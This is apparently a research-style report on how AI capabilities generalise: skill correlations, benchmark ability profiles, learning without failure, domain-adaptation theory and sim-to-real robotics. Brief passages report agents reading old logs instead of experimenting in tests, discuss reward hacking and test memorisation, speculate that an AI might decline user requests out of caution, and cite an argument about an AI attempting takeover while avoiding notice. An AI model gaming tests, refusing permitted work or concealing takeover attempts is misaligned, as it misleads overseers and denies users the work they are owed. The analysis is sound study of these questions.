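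Suppose success in tennis depended equally on a player's serve and the rest of their game, and the two were uncorrelated. The serve would then correlate with overall ability at 0.71. For every ten players whose serve was at least 4 standard deviations above average, more than 400 would have a serve at least 3 above. On the rest of the game, the best of ten players is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, while the best of 400 is about 3 above. Adding the serve and the rest of the game gives a total of 5.5 for the best player in the smaller group and 6 for the best in the larger group, so the champion would probably come from the larger group.

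As the level rises, a smaller share of the people who exceed it on one skill also exceed it on the other. With a correlation of 0.8, about 43% of people above level 2 on one skill are also above level 2 on the other. At level 4, the figure is about 16%. Even so, Lewis points out that someone who has to bet on a basketball player knowing only the players' heights should choose the tallest.

A later reply, *Why the tails sometimes don't come apart* (2026), describes an exception. Arnold Schwarzenegger invested his bodybuilding earnings in Santa Monica property, and each success made the next one easier. This resembles mutualism, in which abilities help each other grow. It would produce more people who are exceptional at several things than the bell-curve formula predicts. The reply leaves open whether AI training works this way.

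### Tasks that need several skills at once

Suppose a task requires level 3 on ten different skills, each of which correlates at 0.8 with A. A learner at level 4 on A has a 63% chance of being good enough at any given one. If the parts of the ten skills that A doesn't predict are independent of each other, the chance of being good enough at all ten is 0.63^10, or about 1%.

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that the ten skills share nothing except what they share with A, so they correlate with one another at only 0.64. If all ten also involved reading diagrams, and A didn't, a learner who was good with diagrams would tend to do better than expected on every one. The chance of having all ten skills rises to about 18% if the remainders correlate at 0.5, and to 63% if they are identical.

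It also matters whether strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. The table gives the chance of success for the same learner at two correlations.

| What the task requires | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 on any one of the ten skills | over 99.9% | 84% |
| An average of 3 across the ten | 85% | 0.1% |
| Level 3 on all ten, identical remainders | 63% | 17% |
| Level 3 on all ten, remainders correlated at 0.5 | 18% | 0.6% |
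| Level 3 on all ten, independent remainders | 1% | about 1 in 50 million |

The first two rows assume independent remainders. Averaging ten skills cancels most of the luck in the remainders, so the learner ends up close to the expected level. This helps at a correlation of 0.8, where the expected level is 3.2, but hurts at 0.55, where it is 2.2.

These chances can change quickly as the learner improves. With a correlation of 0.8 and independent remainders, moving from level 4 to level 5.5 on A raises the chance of having all ten skills from 1% to about 90%. A model might therefore fail at nearly every complicated task of some kind, then succeed at most of them after a moderate general improvement.

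Real test questions combine skills in different ways. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLEVAL*, estimated the skills of 3,811 language models and gave two contrasting examples. One question, about people swapping books, requires keeping track of both the order of events and who has which book. Models with both skills got it right 74% of the time, compared with 33% or 22% for models with only one and 10% for models with neither. The other involves meeting a word limit and adapting a dialogue in Urdu. Models with only the word-limit skill got it right 97% of the time, slightly more often than those with both. Arda and colleagues chose these two questions as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how common each type is.

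### When the learner is a new AI model

All these calculations assume that the learner is typical of the group in which the correlation was measured. A new AI model may not be, because its developers may have trained it differently from earlier models. The ADeLe Team (2026) argues that psychologists can rely on correlations among abilities partly because the pattern in people is stable over time. The pattern among AI models can change with each generation.

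Arda and colleagues found signs that which skills go together also differs between families of models. They looked for one-way links between skills, where models that had mastered one skill had usually mastered the other, but not the reverse. For example, 52 of the 55 models that could work out the combinations in dice rolls had also mastered divisibility rules for factorials, but only 52 of the 167 that knew the divisibility rules could do the dice problems. They repeated the search within each of five families, including Llama and Qwen. For any two families, only 9% to 31% of the links found in at least one of them appeared in both. Some of this mismatch may be noise, since many links disappear when the threshold for mastery changes, but it is still a reason for caution when applying a correlation from one company's models to another's.

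How the model reached its level on A matters even more. If its developers raised it from level 2 to level 4 by drilling only what is specific to A, we should calculate its expected level on B from level 2 on A. Its chance of exceeding level 3 on B is then about 1% at either correlation, instead of the 63% or 17% for a model the formula treats as level 4. The correlation across models also weakens if developers drill some models much more than others.

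Selecting learners by their scores creates a different problem by changing the correlation. Choosing them for their scores on A alone lowers the correlation within the chosen group, but the original formula still gives the right expectation for each learner. Choosing them for their total score is worse because it can make the correlation negative. A reader's comment on Lewis's post gives the example of the SAT, an American university entrance test. If a college admits people with about the same total score, those who are weaker at mathematics must be stronger on the verbal part, so the two scores are negatively correlated among its students even though they are positively correlated among all applicants. A company that releases only models with a high average across benchmarks selects in much the same way.

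The relation between two skills may also change outside the range researchers have observed. If every model in the data scored between −2 and 2 on skill A, the data contain no evidence about a model that scores 4. Height helps in basketball, but Lewis suggests that extreme height might make a player less agile.

Extreme scores can also be misleading if large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. Suppose one model in 10,000 has memorised a test and therefore scores 6 on it, whatever its real ability. Memorisers would be a tiny share of the models scoring above 2, since about 2% of models reach that score without memorising. But only about one model in a billion would score 6 or more without memorising, so memorisers would outnumber other models at that level by about 100,000 to one.

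*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model is trained on a reward that only approximates what people want. If extreme errors in the reward are rare enough, pushing the reward higher also makes the model more useful. If they are more common, a model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than before this training. The reward models tested in 2024 seemed to have errors of the safer type, but this doesn't establish that benchmark scores behave the same way.

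### Matching a model's abilities to a task

One way to avoid depending on other models' scores is to measure task demands and model abilities on the same scales. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) does this with 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale starts at 0 and has written descriptions of the levels up to 5 and beyond. OpenAI's GPT-4o used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

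Two of the scales measure sources of difficulty other than the abilities a question requires. Atypicality measures how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a familiar one. Volume measures how much work a question involves. The 2025 preprint by Zhou and colleagues gives the example of ten simple additions marked as a single question. A model has more chances to make a mistake in ten additions than in one, although they require no more mathematical ability.

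Fifteen models then answered the questions. A model's ability on each scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 abilities make up its profile. One small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on school arithmetic problems, which typically demand only levels 2 and 1 on those scales. It scored 61.8% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems, but only 13.3% on a harder set with demands of around 4 and 5. All three benchmarks are meant to test mathematical reasoning, so a single score for "reasoning" would not have predicted these differences.

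Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model to predict its chance of answering each question correctly. The program used the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. Its score was how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random predictions would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks, but worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks.

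An overall score gets only 0.5 by this measure because it assigns every question the same chance of success. This makes it an easy baseline to beat, though it can still help someone choose between models. The preprint reports that six of the 18 scales predict success about as well as the full set, so most of the improvement apparently comes from knowing how demanding a question is in a few important respects.

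The study is also limited to text, includes few questions at the highest levels, and used models that are now old. According to the preprint, accuracy on new benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The method may therefore work less well for current models, most of which are reasoning models.

A more basic limit is that the "new" tasks were new to the prediction program, but the models may have been trained on similar questions. The study is good evidence that profiles help predict which questions a model will get right, but weaker evidence that they predict success on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

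### One benchmark where profiles held up and one where they failed

In October 2026, Arda and colleagues published a more detailed kind of profile. A language model listed the skills needed for each of 9,523 questions, a program grouped them into 100 skills, and a neural network estimated how well each of 3,811 models had mastered each skill. The system could then choose the model most likely to answer each question correctly. On new questions from five familiar benchmarks, the chosen models answered correctly 65.7% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always using the strongest model.

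Next, they trained the system on three of the benchmarks and tested it on the other two. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Unseen benchmark | Random model | Strongest model | Model chosen by profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (puzzles that need several steps of reasoning) | 41.5 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 43.7 | 73.1 | 41.0 |

On MuSR, choosing a model by its profile was better than choosing at random, but no better than always using the strongest model. On IFEval, it was worse than choosing at random and far worse than relying on overall scores.

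Unlike IFEval, MuSR shares most of its skills with one of the benchmarks used for training. IFEval needs 14 skills that had no training questions, but only 23% of its questions involve any of those skills, so this gap can't explain the whole failure.

The profiles in the *Nature* study carried over better to new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues used 20 benchmarks, and their written scales define a question's difficulty in advance. Arda and colleagues' system had to learn from only three benchmarks how a question's wording relates to its difficulty, and what it learned may not have applied to unfamiliar kinds of instructions.

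Arda and colleagues also measured how much watching a model answer a few questions improves predictions of its benchmark scores. For 200 models that the system hadn't seen before, its predictions were off by 9.5 percentage points on average when it had none of their answers. After 20 answers to well-chosen questions, the error fell to 6.1 points, about the same as after 100 answers to random ones. The system favoured questions that the model had about an even chance of getting wrong, and it learned most about the model's abilities from these.

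## Whether a new task can be mastered without failing at it

The surest way to find out whether a learner can do a new task is to let it try, but it may fail. If knowing-how comes from practice, as juggins assumes, nobody can avoid this risk on a truly new task. Opponents reply that a capable enough learner could work out what to do beforehand and succeed the first time.

The answer affects how people expect AI to develop. If an AI needed a long series of experiments to invent a dangerous technology, people would have many chances to notice and stop it. They could also learn to build safe AI by correcting their mistakes, as engineers learn most things. In *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, the AI safety writer Ruthenis lists both views and attacks their shared assumption that some skills can come only from trial and error.

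### Working out what to do from the rules

Ruthenis starts with rules of thumb. Each one records that, in a certain environment, a certain action tends to achieve a certain goal. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Which actions are good depends only on the goal and on the environment's structure, meaning how it responds to what one does.
2. Practice can therefore help only by revealing that structure.
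3. There are other ways to discover structure.
4. A learner that knows the structure can derive good actions without practising.

Someone who has just heard the rules of tic-tac-toe can see that the centre is a good opening move, because it is on four of the eight winning lines, while a corner is on three and the middle of a side is on two. Similarly, a mathematician who learns a new theorem in a familiar field doesn't find uses for it by writing down random strings of symbols.

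Ruthenis claims only that the centre is a pretty good move. A player who looks further ahead will find that four of the eight replies to a centre opening lose against good play, compared with seven of the eight replies to a corner opening, so the corner is better against someone who replies at random. A player can derive this on paper too, but needs some information about a particular opponent, beyond the rules, to tell whether that opponent replies at random.

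Ruthenis gives two reasons why practice seems indispensable. It is often the easiest way to learn how an environment works, and it builds fast habits, whereas deliberate reasoning is slow. Nobody could win a brawl by reasoning about each muscle. But people have also had some success in areas where a failed attempt kills, so they can't have learned everything there by failing.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because working out the consequences of known rules can be very hard. The rules of Go fit on a page, but AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program mentioned earlier, became good by playing against itself, and every game had a loser. Ruthenis could fairly answer that self-play was a way of calculating what the rules imply, and that the program didn't have to lose to a real opponent. But then a derivation may contain an enormous number of failures inside a computer, so the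 argument is more convincing as a claim about failures in the outside world.

### A pinball table seen only in a photograph

In real environments, learners don't get a list of rules. One reader who replied to the essay gives the example of an unfamiliar pinball table with a slightly uneven surface and worn bumpers. Even a very intelligent player who has only a photograph of the table can't play it at an expert level on the first try, because two tables could look the same in the photograph and need different shots.

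The same reader concedes that a clever player wouldn't need thousands of games. The player could learn enough by rolling the ball across the whole surface from several directions, filming it, and bouncing it off each bumper at various angles. Suitable sensors could even scan the table without anyone playing. Ruthenis replies that the reader has conceded the main point, since practice was useful only as a source of information.

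The two sides agree that someone must gather information about the table and that losing games is only one way to do it, but they still disagree about how much of the necessary information people already have for other tasks. Ruthenis argues that a table's quirks leave little evidence elsewhere, whereas the laws of physics are simple and affect everything, so existing data may already determine how to design new technologies. The essay's author cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which extracted more from existing data than biologists had.

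Critics answer that knowing the laws of physics isn't enough, because nobody can calculate most of their consequences. For example, a full quantum description of 28 electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction requires a number for every possible arrangement, or 10^(3 × 28) = 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers therefore use approximations, and they need measurements to find out where these hold. Another reader of the essay points out that machine learning already helps to select candidate drugs, yet most still fail in testing.

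Neither side's example is decisive. AlphaFold learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had worked out by experiment, then predicted more structures of the same general kind. Designing a molecular machine unlike anything in nature would require much farther transfer. But AlphaFold also weakens the critics' case. It made good predictions without simulating every electron, which shows that a useful answer can take less computation than an exact simulation.

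The reader with the pinball table thinks an AI could measure a library of small structures and predict the properties of many more, so it would need far fewer experiments than people do, but always some. On this view the dispute is largely about speed. People would have much more time to notice an AI that took 50 years to do 500 years of research than one that took five weeks.

### Bounces that nobody can predict

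Some of the information a pinball player would like is impossible to get by any method. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, analyses a simplified table on which a ball bounces between three round disks. Two balls that start almost in the same place hit a disk at slightly different angles, so they move apart afterwards. At each bounce, the distance between their paths grows by a factor of at least

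2 × gap between the disks / radius of a disk

With gaps of 5 cm and disks of radius 2 cm, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by 5. An initial uncertainty the size of an atom, about 10^−10 metres, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

Better instruments help only a little. A camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre allows useful predictions of the ball's path for about three bounces, and making it a million times more accurate adds only eight or nine bounces. Physicists call such systems chaotic, and AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes them as offering diminishing returns to intelligence. A learner can still predict the statistics of some chaotic systems, such as how often the ball leaves on the left.

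Someone who has played the table for years can't predict the thirteenth bounce either, so chaos is not an argument for practice. Heninger explains that professional players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it safely, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that one can sometimes control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) normally swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

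Chaos supports juggins's conclusion that some failures will remain, but only on tasks where the learner can neither avoid the chaos nor control it. The same essay argues that chaos does not rule out successful planning in general, because it would then rule out human achievements too.

### Quantum mechanics from old data

juggins uses a thought experiment to make the case for contact with the world. Imagine an AI that is superb at mathematics but has only nineteenth-century data. juggins thinks it could not have discovered quantum mechanics, the theory of how matter and light behave at very small scales, because the discovery depended on new observations.

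Many of the clues to quantum mechanics already existed by the late 1880s. Physicists had known since the 1870s that cold diamond takes surprisingly little heat to warm up. By 1885 Johann Balmer had found a formula for the wavelengths of visible light hydrogen emits. In 1887 Heinrich Hertz noticed that ultraviolet light made sparks jump more easily between pieces of metal, an early sign of the photoelectric effect. Quantum mechanics later explained all three.

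The first step towards quantum theory came in December 1900, the last month of the nineteenth century, when Max Planck derived a formula for the radiation from hot objects by assuming that energy comes in fixed amounts. He had found the formula that October, after Heinrich Rubens and Ferdinand Kurlbaum measured the radiation at long wavelengths and showed that the accepted formula was wrong there. An AI whose data ended in 1899 would have had weaker evidence that the accepted formula was wrong.

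The full theory of quantum mechanics came in 1925 and 1926, after many more experiments. In 1911, for example, Ernest Rutherford inferred that atoms have a tiny, heavy nucleus because some particles fired at gold foil bounced back. Erwin Schrödinger's 1926 equation reproduces Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of hydrogen's visible light, so an AI that somehow guessed the equation could have checked it against data available in 1885. But it would also have had to guess that hydrogen has a nucleus, and other theories might have fitted the old data equally well.

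An AI could think of a theory without having good reason to believe it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, imagined a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam. He wrote that by the third frame it would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. The blogger titotal argues that the frames would not be enough to deduce the theory. juggins's AI has better evidence, a century of careful measurements, but it faces the same difficulty in choosing between theories. juggins is probably right that this AI could not have established quantum mechanics, but less clearly right that it could not have proposed it.

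Researchers can test this to some extent. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a model with 3.3 billion weights that Michael Hla trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. The model is small by current standards, so any failure might be due to its size rather than its data. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI can independently rediscover a known breakthrough. The AI could request experiments, and the examiners would refuse any that were impossible at the time. Counting the experiments it asked for would directly measure how much new observation it needed.

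Even if the AI needed new observations, it wouldn't necessarily need failures. Rubens and Kurlbaum succeeded in measuring radiation, and their measurements showed that a formula was wrong. A scientist can learn from a wrong prediction much as a neural network learns from an error, but the prediction does no harm unless somebody has relied on it. The thought experiment therefore supports the claim that new knowledge requires contact with the world, but not juggins's separate claim that practice involves failure, although anyone building delicate new apparatus will probably get it wrong a few times.

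### Where the failures go instead

A learner that succeeds at its first real attempt may have failed in a simulation, used records of other people's failures, or worked out what to do from known laws. In the first two cases, failures usually still happen, but elsewhere, and that may be a great improvement.

The first attempt to land people on the Moon, in July 1969, succeeded. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that defends the need for experience, points out that the astronauts had trained exhaustively in simulators and experimental vehicles, sometimes with fatal results. The engineers also had the budget to fail at building rockets until they had learned enough. In 1968, Neil Armstrong ejected from a training craft shortly before it crashed. Much of the learning by failure had taken place on Earth, where most mistakes had less serious consequences.

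A simulation is only useful if it resembles the real task, and someone has to check that it does. According to *Limits to Learning*, AlphaGo Zero could produce almost unlimited training data because people designed Go, so a computer can reproduce the game exactly. Reality has details that nobody designed, so a flight simulator needs measurements of how a real aircraft behaves, including in conditions where it might crash.

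Someone new to a task can learn from other people's failures instead of their own. Many European explorers of the Arctic starved or froze because they didn't know, as the Inuit did, how to hunt the local animals, dress for the cold and build igloos. A newcomer could learn these things from the Inuit without repeating the mistakes of the generations who had worked them out. Some AI agents also try to learn from earlier attempts. The British research agency ARIA (2026) ran tests in which models had to discover the hidden rules of simulated worlds by experiment, and some agents tried to read old logs instead when these were visible.

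Deriving a solution from known laws can help even with a task that is new to everyone, and it doesn't require anyone to have failed at a similar task. Ruthenis argues that engineers could learn the relevant physics from small experiments, few of them involving rockets, and then build a rocket that works the first time. Engineers test prototypes instead because that is far cheaper. A critic replies that the essay gives no example of a major technology developed without practical experience. But if engineers used prototypes because they were cheaper, their past choices are weak evidence about what is possible.

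The laws came from experiments, some of which failed. But the same laws apply to rockets, bridges and pinball tables, so they can be used in every later task. Deriving a solution from them can therefore reduce the total number of failures, whereas practising in a simulator may only move the failures there. Derivation still requires details of the particular case, such as how worn the pinball table's bumpers are.

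### What practice elsewhere can guarantee

Learning theorists have worked out what success in one setting guarantees in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email is spam. Leaving out an allowance for limited data, they proved that

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½ × distance + λ

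Two rules may disagree more often in one setting than in the other. Half the distance is the largest such difference in disagreement rate, over all pairs of rules the learner might adopt. The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error any single rule can achieve, counting its error in the old setting plus its error in the new one.

Suppose a spam filter makes mistakes on 2% of one person's email, and we want to use it for a second person. Half the distance between the two people's email is 8 percentage points. The best single filter would be wrong on 1% of the first person's email and 3% of the second's, so λ, the sum of these errors, is 4%. The filter will be wrong on at most 2 + 8 + 4 = 14% of the second person's email. Training the filter until it made no mistakes on the first person's email would lower this limit only to 12%, because it would remove only the first term.

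A learner can estimate the distance without attempting the new task. In the email example, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a program to tell the two people's messages apart. The harder the messages are to tell apart, the closer the two settings are. But λ includes a rule's error in the new setting, which nobody can measure without some correct answers from that setting.

With an upper limit of 12%, the filter could still make no mistakes. The one-weight network from the start of the report shows why. It had seen only that 2 becomes 6, which fits both "multiply by three" and "square the number and add two". We can make this a yes-or-no question by asking whether the result is more than 20. For an input of 2, the answer is no under both rules. For an input of 5, multiplying by three gives 15, so the answer is no, but squaring and adding two gives 27, so the answer is yes.

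A learner that has practised only on 2 and is tested only on 5 has a practice error of zero under either rule. The two rules agree on 2 and disagree on 5, so half the distance is 100%. One of them is right in both settings, so λ is zero. The limit on the test error is therefore 100%, which guarantees nothing. A learner that has adopted "multiply by three" will make no mistakes in the test if that is the true rule, and will always be wrong if the other rule is true.

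A better learning method would not remove the problem in this example, because the learner's evidence is the same in both cases and whichever answer it gives for 5 is wrong in one of them. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved general results of this type in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, for a learner that has answers from the old setting but only questions from the new one. Such a learner is guaranteed to succeed only if the questions in the two settings are similar and some available rule works well in both. It isn't enough that the same question always has the same answer in both settings, as in the example with 2 and 5.

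Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, later showed that this problem can remain even when a network is trained to represent the two settings in the same way internally, which engineers had hoped would make whatever worked in one work in the other. They constructed a case in which such a network performs well in the old setting but still isn't guaranteed to succeed in the new one. More encouragingly, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that seeing questions from the new setting can help even without their answers, much like scanning the pinball table without playing, although a learner may need a great many questions.

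These theorems concern guarantees over every case that fits the assumptions, so they don't show that a particular learner will fail. A learner that prefers simple rules would choose "multiply by three", and it would usually be right if the world tends to follow simple rules. Ruthenis makes a similar bet about physics. The theorems don't establish whether that bet is good, but they do show that success depends on more than perfect practice.

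### From simulated robots to real ones

Robotics offers a practical test, because a robot can fail millions of times in simulation without breaking anything. Engineers call the mismatch between the simulation and the world the reality gap. They often try to overcome it by randomly varying the simulated friction, weights and lighting, hoping that the real world will resemble another variation.

An early example is the robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary program chose the moves, and a neural network trained on about 13,000 years of simulated experience controlled the fingers. In 2019 OpenAI reported that the real hand solved the cube 60% of the time when this took 15 turns, but only 20% when it took 26. If each turn had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 97% in the first case and 94% in the second. A small gap between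 simulation and reality can therefore cause frequent failure on a long task.

More recent work often combines simulated practice with some experience of the real task. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025), by Maddukuri and colleagues, tested this on a robot arm and a humanoid robot. Adding simulated data to the real data improved performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even when the simulation differed noticeably from reality.

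That improvement is evidence that failures in a simulator can replace some real-world practice. But it doesn't show that they can replace all of it, because the robots also learned from real data. Real data doesn't have to come from failures either, since a person can guide a robot through a task correctly and let it imitate the movements. As with the astronauts, the learner's first attempt may go well because somebody else has already learned how to do the task.

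### Attempting more than one can do reliably

Whether the remaining failures matter depends partly on what a system attempts. The incompetence gap is the difference between the tasks it attempts and the tasks it can do reliably. This gap may stay the same as the system improves if its users keep giving it harder work. juggins expects something like this, because companies will release impressive systems that also get many things wrong.

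Suppose a system attempts 1,000 tasks, succeeding 99.9% of the time on 900 of them and 70% of the time on the other 100. It will fail about once on the first group and about 30 times on the second, so a tenth of the tasks account for about 97% of the failures. Refusing those 100 tasks would prevent nearly all of the failures, but the system would need to know which tasks were hard, and its owner would have to accept that it did less.

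A system might also become cautious on its own. juggins suggests that an AI that knows it could destroy itself by mistake may be reluctant to do some of what people ask. This caution would narrow the gap, but only for mistakes the AI recognised as possible.

Even if there is always a harder task, a system doesn't have to attempt it. A very capable AI might achieve most of what it wants, or what its users want, with tasks well within its abilities and only a few risky first attempts. If it needs three such attempts, each independent and 90% likely to succeed, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at all three. If it needs a hundred, the chance falls to about one in 38,000. The number of unavoidable first attempts therefore matters as much as how well the system generalises, and nobody knows that number for the projects that worry people most.

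Sometimes only one attempt out of many has to succeed. A system that tries a hundred different plans, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 99.4% chance that at least one will work, though on average 95 will fail. That is a good strategy for finding a new material in a laboratory, but a bad one if each failure injures someone or draws attention that an AI is trying to avoid. *Limits to Learning* argues that an AI trying to take over the world would have to learn by failing conspicuously, which would give people a chance to respond.

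The calculation also assumes that the plans fail for unrelated reasons. If all hundred rely on the same belief about how the world works, and there is a 30% chance that this belief is wrong, the chance of success can't exceed 70% however many plans the system tries. If the wrong belief fits everything the system has seen, thinking for longer won't necessarily expose the mistake, but one small experiment might.
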